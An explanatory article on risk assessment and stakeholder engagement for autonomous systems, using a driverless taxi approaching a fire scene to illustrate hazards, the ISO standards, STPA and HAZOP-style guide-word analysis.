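# Risk assessment and mitigation for autonomous systems, and what stakeholder engagement changes

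## What risk assessment for autonomous systems involves

Risk assessment means working out how a system could cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Mitigation means making that harm less likely or less severe. Engineers have done both for railways, aircraft and chemical plants for decades, usually with a person in charge of the machine while it runs. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts in its surroundings without a person controlling each action. Because nobody is at the controls to notice unexpected problems and improvise, the designers have to anticipate more of them beforehand.

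Autonomy is not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Docklands Light Railway in London, which has a good safety record and runs in a tightly controlled setting, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals regulate the trains. A driverless car works without such barriers, among people who do as they please, and its goal is not fully specified. A human driver going from York to London fills in the details on the way, but the developers of a driverless car must settle them in advance or leave them to machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following written rules.

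The same difficulty arises with cars and taxis, care and factory robots, drones and other aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) works through eleven cases, among them a drone that inspects mines and a robot that helps with hospital triage, and still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Many of the standards discussed below come from road vehicles.

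### A taxi, a street and a fire crew

Suppose that late one evening a driverless taxi carrying one passenger turns into a narrow residential street where a house is on fire. The crew has parked an engine at the kerb and run a hose across the road from a hydrant, and a firefighter is waving traffic back. A remote assistant at the company that operates the fleet can answer the taxi's requests for advice but does not steer it. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) describes a real case, and *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the US road safety regulator sees a "pattern".

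A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned want to prevent, such as death, injury, damage or loss of dignity. The list of losses depends on who draws it up. The crew wants to keep its water, and the family wants to keep its house. The passenger wants to get out unhurt, and the company also wants its car back undamaged.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Here, the hazard is that the taxi is moving towards a hose that its software does not treat as an obstacle. The taxi does little harm if it bumps over the hose while it is still empty, but the same hazard may cut off the water supply to two firefighters inside the house who depend on it.

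*Risk* combines how severe a possible loss is with how likely it is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a fleet of autonomous vehicles meets a fire hose laid across the road 200 times a year and drives over it one time in ten, or 20 times a year. If one crossing in 20 cuts off water that somebody needs, the fleet causes one such loss a year. If the developers then retrain the software so that it misses only one hose in a hundred, the fleet makes two crossings a year and causes one loss in ten years. The risk that remains after a safeguard is called the *residual risk*. The company can measure the miss rate on a test track, but the fire service is better placed to know how often crews lay hoses across roads and what happens when one bursts.

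The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions (places, roads, weather, times) in which the developers intend the system to work. The taxi's might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 40 miles an hour, day or night, without snow. The burning house is well within those limits. The company could exclude active fire scenes, but a fire can start after the taxi has set off, and the taxi must recognise the scene before it can detect that it has left its domain. McDermid and colleagues devote a whole phase of their method to staying safe outside the intended conditions.

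A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the taxi's safety case, the claim might be that the fleet copes with emergency scenes. The argument would be that the software recognises hoses and hand signals and stops well short of the scene, and the evidence would be test results.

Safety cases are also acquiring legal weight. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) describes two texts, both centred on a safety case. One is a template that countries such as the United States and China may choose to write into their own law. The other will bind the countries that apply it, but it was not yet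 in force in early December 2026 because governments had six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) reads the draft template as requiring a manufacturer to argue that the residual risk is below the level of "unreasonable risk", and as setting no numerical performance requirements.

### Why a search for broken parts falls short

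Safety engineers have long assessed risk by looking for possible failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's parts, ask how each could fail, and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the failures that could cause it, combining them with AND or OR. If they can assign each failure a probability, they can calculate the probability of the accident.

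Both methods break the system into parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out when this is valid. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system, feedback loops must not matter, and analysts must be able to study interactions two at a time. Older electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software and people do not. A program may do the wrong thing every time it meets a situation that its requirements left out, whereas a bearing wears out at random.

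Most of their examples are accidents in which it is hard to identify a part that broke. By their account, the landing legs of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, set off false sensor signals as they unfolded. Such signals were normal, but the software requirements didn't include them, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the ground. Another example involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental firm had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device and the ferries both worked properly, but the ferries' motion disabled every one of those cars, and the service stopped until tow trucks arrived. A ferry worker might have spotted the problem quickly if the rental firm had consulted one.

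Leveson and Thomas developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method for finding hazards in the commands and feedback that pass between people, software and machines. Their claim that it beats every older method needs outside support because the method is their own. The accidents are good evidence for a narrower claim.

The taxi can go wrong in the same way. Its lidar, a laser scanner, correctly detects a low ridge across the road. The perception software was trained on many speed bumps but hardly any fire hoses, so it labels the ridge as something a car can drive over. The planning software slows the car, as it should for a bump, the brakes and steering respond correctly, and the taxi rolls onto the hose. An FMEA that examined the lidar, the computer and the brakes in turn could contain no errors and still miss this accident.

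An analyst can add "software fails to recognise a hose" to a fault tree only after thinking of hoses, and the tree gives little help with that. HAZOP, a hazard and operability study, helps by prompting the analyst with guide words like "late" or "more". The probability of this failure is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how often fires, hydrants and taxis coincide, which is not a property of any part of the car. Failure analysis is still needed because brakes fail and radio links drop. McDermid and colleagues keep FMEA in their method, alongside an analysis of machine-learning errors such as missed objects.

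A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how a precaution that works for one car can fail across a fleet. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which is the driverless taxi company Waymo's own account and should be read with some caution, reports that the cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as designed, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. The cars occasionally asked a remote assistant to confirm their choice, a precaution that dated from the early days of the service and had worked in smaller outages. With a large part of the city dark, the requests arrived all at once, a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the jams. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and described an "operational management failure".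 A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) adds that some of the taxis were blocking one another, a problem that is hard to solve if each car is treated as a separate system.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

The car industry has separate standards for two kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, in which an electrical or electronic system departs from what its designers intended. Its current edition dates from 2018, and the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists a revision at the working-draft stage. ISO 21448 covers *functional insufficiency*, in which a system works as built but its design cannot cope with a situation it meets. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this "correct but inadequate function".

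In the introduction to ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) distinguishes that standard from ISO 26262. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses what happens when the equipment deviates from it, while ISO 21448 addresses whether the intended function itself is safe. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, meaning a defect present in the design from the start, but separates the two because they require different measures.

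On the street with the hose, the division looks like this:

| What goes wrong | Kind of cause | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The camera's image chip fails and the software receives no picture | Malfunction | ISO 26262 |
| The camera works, and the software classes the hose as a bump | Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 |
| The remote assistant has forty requests waiting and answers too late | Weakness in remote assistance | ISO 21448 |
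| An intruder takes over the taxi's data link | Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The remote assistant belongs in the table because ISO 21448 explicitly covers remote help that can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. An analysis of the car alone would leave out the weakness that the San Francisco power cut exposed.

ISO distinguishes two forms of functional insufficiency, which need different repairs. If the specification omits fire hoses lying across the road, the specification is insufficient. ISO's example is a road sign so uncommon that the specification leaves it out. If the specification includes hoses but the sensors cannot detect a flat, wet one at night in time to stop, the performance is insufficient. Developers can measure weak performance themselves. More test driving may never expose an omission from the specification, since the tests are based on the same document, but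 a firefighter who reads it might notice that hoses are missing. Both kinds of insufficiency have no effect until they meet what ISO calls a triggering condition, such as a hose across a dark road.

The boundary between the standards is unclear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which is partly a hardware fault and partly a weather problem. It also notes that a sensor that drifts out of alignment with age may fall under either standard, depending on the analysis. A company with a separate team for each standard has to make sure someone is responsible for such cases. For components that rely on AI, a further document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends both standards, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

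### The order of work

Methods differ in their details and in how they count their steps (McDermid and colleagues have eight phases), but the work generally runs as follows:

1. Scope: state what the system does, where, and who takes part in the analysis.
2. Hazards: find the states that could lead to a loss.
3. Risk: judge how severe and how likely each loss is, and whether the risk is acceptable.
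4. Safeguards: change the design, the rules of operation or the domain.
5. Safety case: set out the argument and the evidence.
6. Review: have other people look for the holes in it.
7. Use: watch the system at work and learn from what happens.

Findings at each step can send the team back to earlier ones. If the developers make the taxi stop dead whenever it detects a hose, that safeguard creates a new hazard, because the taxi may now block the second fire engine. The team then has to return to step 2. Moving a system to a new place can send the team back to step 1. McDermid and colleagues observe that the same humanoid robot has different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until trials on a physical test rig showed gaps. According to Sidley, the draft UN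 template requires manufacturers to investigate what happens in service and use the findings to refine the hazards they have identified.

### What engagement might change

Stakeholder engagement means bringing operators, affected people and others with an interest into the analysis or the decision. Operators run, supervise or assist the system, like the remote assistant in the example. Affected people (the passenger, the fire crew, the family in the house and the neighbours) bear its risks whether or not they use it. Many people recommend engagement, but the evidence for it has to show whether it changes which hazards the analysis finds, and whether it changes which hazards people accept.

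Identifying a hazard and deciding whether its risk is tolerable are separate parts of risk assessment, and stakeholders may influence one without the other. A firefighter may tell a company about a hazard involving fire hoses, and the company may record it, judge it rare and continue as before. Residents may also refuse a risk that engineers thought tolerable, even if everyone already knew about the hazard.

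To show that engagement changes what an analysis finds, one would compare hazard lists from teams with and without stakeholders, and check that the additions are real, serious and absent from the other list. A longer list alone proves little, since adding any person or more time will lengthen it. To show that engagement changes what people accept, one would look for a decision that came out differently, such as a stricter threshold, an added safeguard, or a street that the taxis now avoid. ISO leaves room for such decisions by defining unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts", which a company cannot determine through track testing.

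It also matters what counts as engagement. FireRescue1's *Survey asks fire, EMS and police* (2026) reports on a University of California, Berkeley, survey that asks emergency crews what it is like to work around driverless vehicles. The results could influence vehicle design, among other things, and could add hazards to a risk assessment. Waymo describes its own engagement with first responders partly in terms of training, and says it has trained more than 25,000 of them to deal with its cars. The training may well prevent accidents, but it passes knowledge from the company to the crews, and both questions are about what the company learns from the crews.

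## Setting the limits of the analysis and choosing who takes part

Before looking for hazards, the team has to draw a boundary round the system, describe the conditions in which the system will run and list the losses it wants to prevent. The later steps are unlikely to find a hazard that arises outside the boundary or leads only to a loss that nobody listed.

### Drawing the boundary

A system boundary separates what the team can change from what it has to take as given. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw it around the parts that the designers have some control over. In one of their examples, a nuclear power station, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. The engineers control neither, so the hazard they work on is the release. Deaths still count as a loss, even though they would happen outside the boundary.

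For the taxi, the obvious boundary is the car itself, including its sensors, software, brakes and doors. Within that boundary, the team can ask whether the car recognises a hose, but it has little reason to ask about the remote assistant's queue of requests, the fire service's dispatcher or the fire crew. The dispatcher had the address of the burning house several minutes before the taxi turned into the street, but an analysis of the car has no place to record that nobody passed it on. The fire crew may need to move the taxi or talk to someone at the company, but the team would treat them only as obstacles.

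A wider boundary could include the operating company and its exchanges with the dispatcher. The company does not command the dispatcher, but it could ask the fire service for the addresses of current incidents and route its cars round them. Only the fire service can say whether that is feasible, so the choice of boundary depends partly on who takes part in the analysis.

Each added party brings more messages and commands to analyse, so the team has to set a limit. It should record what it leaves out as an assumption that somebody can check. For example, a firefighter could quickly confirm or reject the assumption that "the crew will close the street with cones before it lays hose". However, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, says an organisation should identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control".

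### Describing the operating domain

The taxi's operational design domain, which covers mapped streets and excludes snow, is still too vague for an engineer to test. It does not specify the age of the map, or whether a forecast, a camera or a person at the depot is used to determine that it is snowing. For each condition, the team needs to state how the taxi will detect that the condition no longer holds, and what the taxi will do then.

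Descriptions built from road types and weather also tend to miss what people do in the street. Road works, funerals, school drop-off and fires can all change a road for an hour or a week without appearing on the map. Residents know many of these patterns and could tell the company, for example, that on bin day their street has room for one car and no room to turn.

### Listing the losses

In Leveson and Thomas's procedure for defining losses, the team identifies the stakeholders, asks what each of them values or wants to achieve, and turns each answer into a loss. The list may include any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, but an entry should not name a component or a cause. For example, "the software misses the hose" is a cause, and the resulting injury is the loss. The team should also record any losses it deliberately excludes.

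For the street with the fire, the list might read:

- L1: death or injury of anyone in the taxi, in the house or on the street
- L2: a fire that spreads because the crew loses water or time
- L3: damage to the taxi, the fire engine or other property
- L4: loss of privacy or dignity, for instance when the taxi's cameras film a family standing outside in their nightclothes
- L5: a trip that the passenger cannot finish
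- L6: loss of the company's permit or of public trust

A team of engineers would probably write L1, L3, L5 and L6 on their own. The crew is more likely to supply L2, and the family L4. Leveson and Thomas note that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses, a list that does not include a family whose house is on fire.

### How an air-taxi study ranked its losses

In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how they arrived at such a list for battery-powered air taxis that take off and land vertically. Their example was a route from London Heliport to Silverstone Aerodrome. They assumed a pilot on board and no autonomous flight, so the study provides evidence about engagement but little about autonomy.

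The analysts drafted five losses from their own experience, and the stakeholders reviewed and ranked them. Death or injury to crew, passengers or people outside the aircraft came first. Damage to the aircraft or its surroundings came second, and failure of the transport mission came third. Loss of customer satisfaction or public confidence was fourth, and failure to meet the air-taxi company's business goal was last.

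The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) helped commission the work, and its full report, *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations*, lists the stakeholders. They were the CAA itself, the aircraft operators Flexjet and Bristow, the air traffic provider NATS, the British Helicopter Association, the landing-site company Skyports, the manufacturers Lilium and Vertical Aerospace, and helicopter pilots. The list includes no group for passengers or for residents under the flight path. Local authorities might have spoken for residents, but they appear only as part of the system under study.

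The list of losses includes residents, both as people a crash might injure and as a public whose confidence the industry might lose, but it omits noise and privacy. Residents would probably also have put death and injury first, so involving them might not have changed the top of the ranking. They could have added losses to the list, though, and this would have mattered because the losses shaped the rest of the work. The analysts found 317 unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard, and linked each one to the losses it could cause. They scored the commands partly by the rank of those losses and took 110 forward for detailed study. If a command's only effect was to wake residents at night, the analysts would have had no loss to link it to.

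The boundary had a similar effect. After discussions with the stakeholders, the team left out local landowners, emergency services outside the landing sites, and the power and data networks. The CAA report also assumes a safe and reliable battery system and puts fire hazards out of scope. Together, these choices meant that the study did not consider how a town's fire crew would deal with a burning air taxi. The study was about coordination between aviation organisations, though, and on that subject it found 56 safety requirements that existing regulations, policies and procedures did not cover, 27 of which also applied to today's helicopters. Elizebeth and colleagues suggest including the local emergency authorities in future work.

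### Finding the people

An existing group of industry and government safety specialists led the air-taxi study, and its members were the natural people to ask. A team that wants to look beyond its usual contacts can ask five questions about the system it has described.

| Question | On the street with the fire |
|---|---|
| Who commands the system? | The passenger who sets the destination, the remote assistant, the fleet managers, the engineers who send software updates |
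| Who can stop it? | The remote assistant, a firefighter or police officer in the road, the authority that can suspend the permit |
| Who is near it? | The fire crew, neighbours on the pavement, cyclists, the passenger |
| Who depends on the same space? | The dispatcher sending a second engine, ambulance crews, a neighbour whose carer arrives by car |
| Who cannot refuse it? | The family in the house, firefighters on duty, residents who have never booked a taxi |

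The last question helps the company identify people it would not meet as customers. A passenger who distrusts the taxi can book another one, but residents still have to use the street where it drives. The same is true of a hospital patient in a corridor that a delivery robot uses.

ISO defines a stakeholder as a person or organisation that can affect a decision, be affected by it or "perceive themselves to be affected", which is broad enough to cover every row. Under that definition, residents remain stakeholders even if a company shows that their fears are unfounded. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) set out a process for automated vehicles with four roles: coordinators of the vehicle's self-monitoring, safety engineers, system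 architects and experts on individual functions. Those roles are reasonable for deciding how a vehicle should measure its own performance. But when a safety document reports "stakeholder involvement", the only people involved may have been engineers.

Answering the five questions will usually identify more people than a team can invite. People who know something the team does not should join early, since they may change which hazards it finds. Others may have no technical knowledge to add but a great deal to lose, and the reason to include them is the later decision about which risks are tolerable.

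### Choosing a form of engagement

ISO separates communication, in which an organisation shares information, from consultation, in which participants give feedback "with the expectation that it will contribute to and shape decisions". Waymo's training of first responders is mainly communication. The forms of engagement below all allow for feedback, but they differ in cost and in how much participants can influence a decision. The ratings are rough judgements, and much depends on how a company runs each form.

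| Form | Cost | When it can still change the design | Power of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Low: an hour or two each | At any stage, but most before the team settles the losses | Low: the analyst decides what to keep |
| Written consultation | Low to moderate | While the document is still a draft | Low, unless the company has to answer each comment |
| Joint workshop | Moderate: several people's time at once | During scoping and the search for hazards | Moderate: participants can challenge the analysts and one another |
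| Co-design | High: repeated sessions over months | From first concept until the main hardware and software choices | High: participants help to create the options |
| Standing panel | High, and it continues | At every stage, including changes after launch | Moderate, or high if the panel can delay or veto a change |
| Public hearing | Moderate to high | Late: usually permits, routes and hours, seldom software | Low over the design, sometimes high over the permit |

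The air-taxi study tried two of these forms. Group sessions with all the organisations worked for setting the boundary, identifying the losses and modelling the system. They were less effective for the long lists of unsafe commands and their causes, so the analysts sorted the findings by organisation and reviewed them with each one separately. This makes sense because a landing-site manager, for example, has little to add about the regulator's paperwork. But in separate reviews, the organisations don't hear each other's disagreements.

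When individual participants scored the same unsafe command for factors such as criticality and likelihood, their answers differed considerably. Elizebeth and colleagues mention group scoring as one remedy but chose a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from the range of answers to test how far the result depends on them. Analysts can use the simulation to check whether a disagreement affects the ranking, but they have to ask participants to learn the reasons behind it, such as whether a pilot rated the command as more likely because she had seen it happen.

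For the taxi, a sensible mix of methods would start with interviews at a fire station and with remote assistants, without the assistants' managers present. A workshop could then bring the crew, the dispatcher and the assistants together around a map of the street. A paid standing panel might suit residents better, because their concerns will change as the fleet grows.

### What standards and law require

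Four documents often come up in discussions of consultation, but only the EU AI Act is law. The other three are voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them binding.

ISO 31000 recommends consulting "appropriate" stakeholders at every step and taking their views into account when setting the criteria for judging risks. It uses "should" throughout, and the organisation decides who is appropriate. The 2018 edition is current, and its planned replacement, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), was still a committee draft in March 2026.

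IEEE 7000, a standard the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, describes a process in which a project team draws out stakeholders' values, ranks them and turns them into design requirements. Companies can choose whether to claim conformance, but those that do must follow the process.

UL 4600 is a standard for building and evaluating the safety argument of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers interactions with people who are not operating the vehicle, including firefighters. An analysis can consider how firefighters might behave without consulting them, and the scope alone does not require consultation. The text may change. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US consumer product safety regulator, announced a public committee meeting for April 2026 on proposals that included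 an example safety case. A firefighter could in principle have attended.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain deployers, or organisations that use a high-risk AI system, to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand (European Union, 2024, *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*). These deployers include public bodies, private providers of public services and some users in banking and insurance. The duty is to carry out the assessment. Recital 96 adds that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups (European Union, 2024), but a recital helps courts to interpret a law and creates no obligation of its own.

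Few of the machines in this field would come under Article 27. It applies to listed uses of AI, such as credit scoring, and road vehicles have their own approval law, so the taxi company would probably not have to carry out that assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation, the high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The amendment also takes machinery, which includes many robots, out of the full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must instead write certain requirements of the Act into machinery law, and Article 27 is not among them.

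### How engagement goes wrong

Because so little engagement is required, its quality depends mostly on the company. An outsider can check some of it from the dates in the paperwork. If the company had chosen its sensors and announced a launch before it sent the first invitation, participants could no longer change much. Firefighters who join at the concept stage might ask for a way to move the taxi from outside, but those who join a month before launch are likely to be given a leaflet. Even the air-taxi stakeholders, who took part from the first step, were given a list of losses that the analysts had already drafted. People who receive a draft may correct its wording without asking what is missing.

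Comparing the attendance list with the answers to the five questions shows whom the company left out. The list also shows how many people represented each group. Elizebeth and colleagues acknowledge that a single person carried out some of their reviews on behalf of a whole organisation, and that the results reflected that person's viewpoint. One officer from headquarters represents a fire service poorly, particularly if he has not laid a hose at night for ten years.

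Unpaid work further skews who takes part. In the first phase of the air-taxi project, which dealt with helicopters, stakeholders met for five in-person workshops between March and November 2023. The CAA thanks its own experts, who "volunteered their time in the face of a multitude of other pressures". Those experts had an employer with an interest in the result, whereas a neighbour who works shifts would have had to give up time, and perhaps wages, for each meeting. One sign of this problem is that attendance shrinks until only salaried representatives remain. Companies can reduce it by paying participants and by meeting fire crews at their station instead of at an office.

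The hardest failure to spot is stakeholder input that changes nothing. Elizebeth and colleagues print only the final list of losses, so a reader cannot tell whether the stakeholders' review added, removed or reworded any of them. The helicopter phase of the CAA report is a more worrying example, because stakeholders already knew about some of the unsafe control actions but nobody had corrected them. The report attributes this partly to people treating them as one-off experiences, and partly to the lack of any earlier rigorous analysis that set them out.

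The team would benefit from a simple log of who made each comment, what the team did about it and why. If a firefighter says that crews often lay the hose before they put out cones, the entry might read "assumption about cones withdrawn, night-time hose test added", or "no change" followed by a reason that the firefighter can read and dispute.

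## Finding hazards with guide words

Once the team has drawn a boundary and listed the losses, it can start looking for hazards. In a HAZOP, a method chemical engineers developed in the early 1970s, the team goes through the system one function at a time and applies a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late", to each. In a chemical plant, for example, the team applies "more" to the flow in a pipe by asking what could push too much liquid through it and what would happen then.

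The team looks for deviations from the design intent, which is the behaviour the designers want from a function. A deviation doesn't require a broken part, so a HAZOP can find functional insufficiencies as well as malfunctions.

### The procedure

The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), lists seven basic guide words (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) and four for time and order (early, late, before, after). For each function, the team works roughly as follows:

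1. State what the function should do, and in what conditions.
2. Apply a guide word and describe the resulting deviation in a full sentence.
3. List the plausible causes. If there are none, write that down and go on to the next word.
4. Follow the effects until they reach a loss, or until it is clear that they don't.
5. Note any existing protection.
6. Record an action and the person responsible for it, or the reason for doing nothing.

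The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), an Australian guide for hazardous plants, recommends that the meeting concentrate on finding problems and leave difficult solutions for later. It also recommends recording existing safeguards even when no action follows. Otherwise, an engineer might remove one years later without knowing why it was there.

### Who sits in the room

The NSW Department of Planning suggests a HAZOP team of five to eight people. The leader should have HAZOP experience and be independent of the operating company, and somebody else should take the minutes. Designers explain what each part should do, and operating staff know what happens in practice. At least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes.

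For the taxi, the team might consist of an outside leader, a recorder, a perception engineer, a planning engineer, a remote assistant, a fleet manager with a budget and a firefighter. The perception engineer knows what the training images contained, and the planning engineer knows how the taxi reacts to each kind of report. The remote assistant knows how long requests wait on a bad night. The firefighter knows when the hose comes off the engine and who is likely to be standing in the road then.

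Companies may be tempted to let an employee stand in for the user. Pumfrey's *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999) describes a trial on an aircraft electronics system in which the stand-in was a member of the group that had specified the system. The stand-in was forceful and the designer was reserved, and Pumfrey, who led the sessions as an outsider and the youngest person present, found the discussion hard to control. A stand-in can ask awkward questions but is poorly placed to notice what the specification leaves out.

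### Five guide words for computer-based systems

Words like "more" and "reverse" suit liquids better than data. Pumfrey therefore developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. The analyst applies five guide words to each piece of information that passes between components. The table below applies them to the command that opens a care robot's gripper when the robot is handing a patient a cup of hot tea.

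| Guide word | Meaning | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The information never arrives | It keeps hold of the cup while the patient tugs at it |
| Commission | Information arrives when none should | It drops the cup on the way across the room |
| Early | The information arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to another event | It lets go before the patient has a grip |
| Late | The information arrives too late, by the clock or relative to another event | It lets go suddenly, when the patient is already pulling hard |
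| Value | The information has the wrong content | It opens the gripper halfway, and the cup tips |

Pumfrey began with a more elaborate scheme that gave each type of data its own precisely defined guide words. The team in the aircraft trial spent much of its time arguing over the definitions and concluded that they hindered the analysis. Pumfrey dropped the definitions and came to see guide words mainly as prompts for discussion, which a team should interpret freely.

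He also recommends working backwards from the system's outputs, because software can cause harm only through them. If no deviation in an output is hazardous, the team can quickly review anything that feeds only that output. For the taxi, the team would start with the brake and steering commands, then work back through the planning software to perception. By then, the team would already know that a missing brake command near a hose is dangerous.

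### A worked table for the taxi

The function here is "detect and classify an emergency scene". Its design intent might be to report any emergency scene on the route, including the positions of vehicles, people and equipment, in time for the taxi to stop before reaching it. The entries below are invented, but they show how much detail a useful table needs.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Effects | Existing protection | Action |
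|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The software never reports the scene | Smoke hides the crew; the training images include few fires at night | The taxi enters at normal speed and may hit a firefighter or cross the hose | Obstacle braking for people and vehicles, but not for a flat hose | Test at night with smoke and a hose; ask the fire service for live incident addresses |
| Commission | The software reports a scene where there is none | Flashing lights on a recovery lorry; a fire engine parked outside its station | The taxi stops in traffic and may block an ambulance | A remote assistant can overrule the report | Measure false reports per 1,000 miles, and the assistant's response time when busy |
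| Early | The software classifies the scene before the crew has laid the hose, and keeps that result | The software classifies each scene only once | The taxi starts to pass a "parked fire engine" as the crew pulls the hose across | None | Repeat the classification until the taxi has left the street |
| Late | The report comes when the taxi is already beside the engine | A van at the corner blocks the view; the software waits for several matching images | The taxi stops on the hose, or where the second engine needs to park | Emergency braking, which shortens the stop but does not choose a good place for it | Slow down at the first flashing light, before classification is complete |
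| Value | The report has the wrong content: the hose is a "speed bump", or "go back" is "come through" | Few hoses in the training images; hand signals vary between crews | The taxi slows, rolls onto the hose and cuts off the water | The lower speed for bumps limits damage to the car only | Treat any unknown ridge near an emergency vehicle as impassable; film local crews' signals |

Each guide word can produce several deviations, so a full study would have more than five rows. Some deviations fit in more than one row. If the software reports the fire engine but leaves out the hose, one analyst may call that an omission and another a wrong value. Pumfrey accepts either classification as long as the team is consistent.

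The "early" row is easy to miss because early recognition sounds like an advantage. A firefighter knows that a fire scene changes every minute, but an engineer who thinks of it as a fixed arrangement of objects has no reason to worry about recognizing something early. Using guide words therefore requires someone in the room who knows enough to answer the questions they prompt.

### Three studies of robots

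In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) applied guide words to diagrams of how people would use a robot. The method covers three types of model in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for software design. Use cases describe tasks and the conditions that must hold before, during and after them. Sequence diagrams show the messages and physical contacts between robot and person in order. State machines show how the robot switches between modes.

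One of the robots, from a French project called MIRAS, was a motorised walking frame that helped frail patients to stand up, walk and sit down. The battery had to have enough charge for the standing-up operation. Applying "no" to this condition gave a scenario in which the robot starts to lift a patient when its charge is too low and stops halfway, so that the patient loses balance. The analyst recommended working out the highest possible power consumption in advance and using the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. Applying "other than" gave a scenario in which the robot wrongly detects a low battery and does not start, which confuses the patient but causes no injury.

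The other two projects, PHRIENDS and SAPHARI, involved mobile robots with arms that worked near people in factories. In each project, one analyst did most of the work, in less than half a person-month. The figures below combine use cases and sequence diagrams.

| Project | Deviations considered | Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
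| MIRAS | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

A safety analyst and robot experts had already identified eight hazards for MIRAS in a workshop, which allowed a comparison with HAZOP-UML. Guiochet reports that the HAZOP-UML analyst found all eight and eight more, including a patient who falls without setting off an alarm and a robot that keeps moving when it should have switched to a safe mode. Another new hazard was that the robot could disturb medical staff during an intervention, which matters most in an emergency. The analyst found this hazard through only one of the 317 deviations considered in the use cases.

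Use cases revealed 14 of the 16 hazards and sequence diagrams 13, and each revealed some that the other missed. For the state machine, the analyst examined another 215 deviations and found eight hazards, all of which had already appeared in the other diagrams. Guiochet still sees some value in analyzing the state machine because it led to different safety recommendations. A team with little time could leave that analysis until last.

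The comparison is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the guide words. The method's developers ran the test, and Guiochet does not compare the hours spent on the two exercises. The analyst also had detailed diagrams of every planned use. Drawing those diagrams may have accounted for much of the gain, and Guiochet gives them a good deal of the credit.

It is also unclear how much hospital staff contributed. Doctors checked the MIRAS diagrams before the analysis and helped validate the results, but only a safety analyst and robot experts took part in the original workshop. The analyst may have found the hazard to medical staff through the guide word, something a doctor had added to a diagram, or both. A nurse at the workshop might have raised it early on.

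### Guide words for machine-learned perception

Pumfrey's early scheme separated values outside the possible range, which software can catch with a simple check, from values that are wrong but plausible. Machine-learned perception often produces plausible errors. The message "Speed bump, 20 metres ahead" is well formed even if the object is a hose. If the software misses the hose entirely, the list of objects still looks normal. The guide word "value" therefore covers too many kinds of error, and the team needs more specific prompts.

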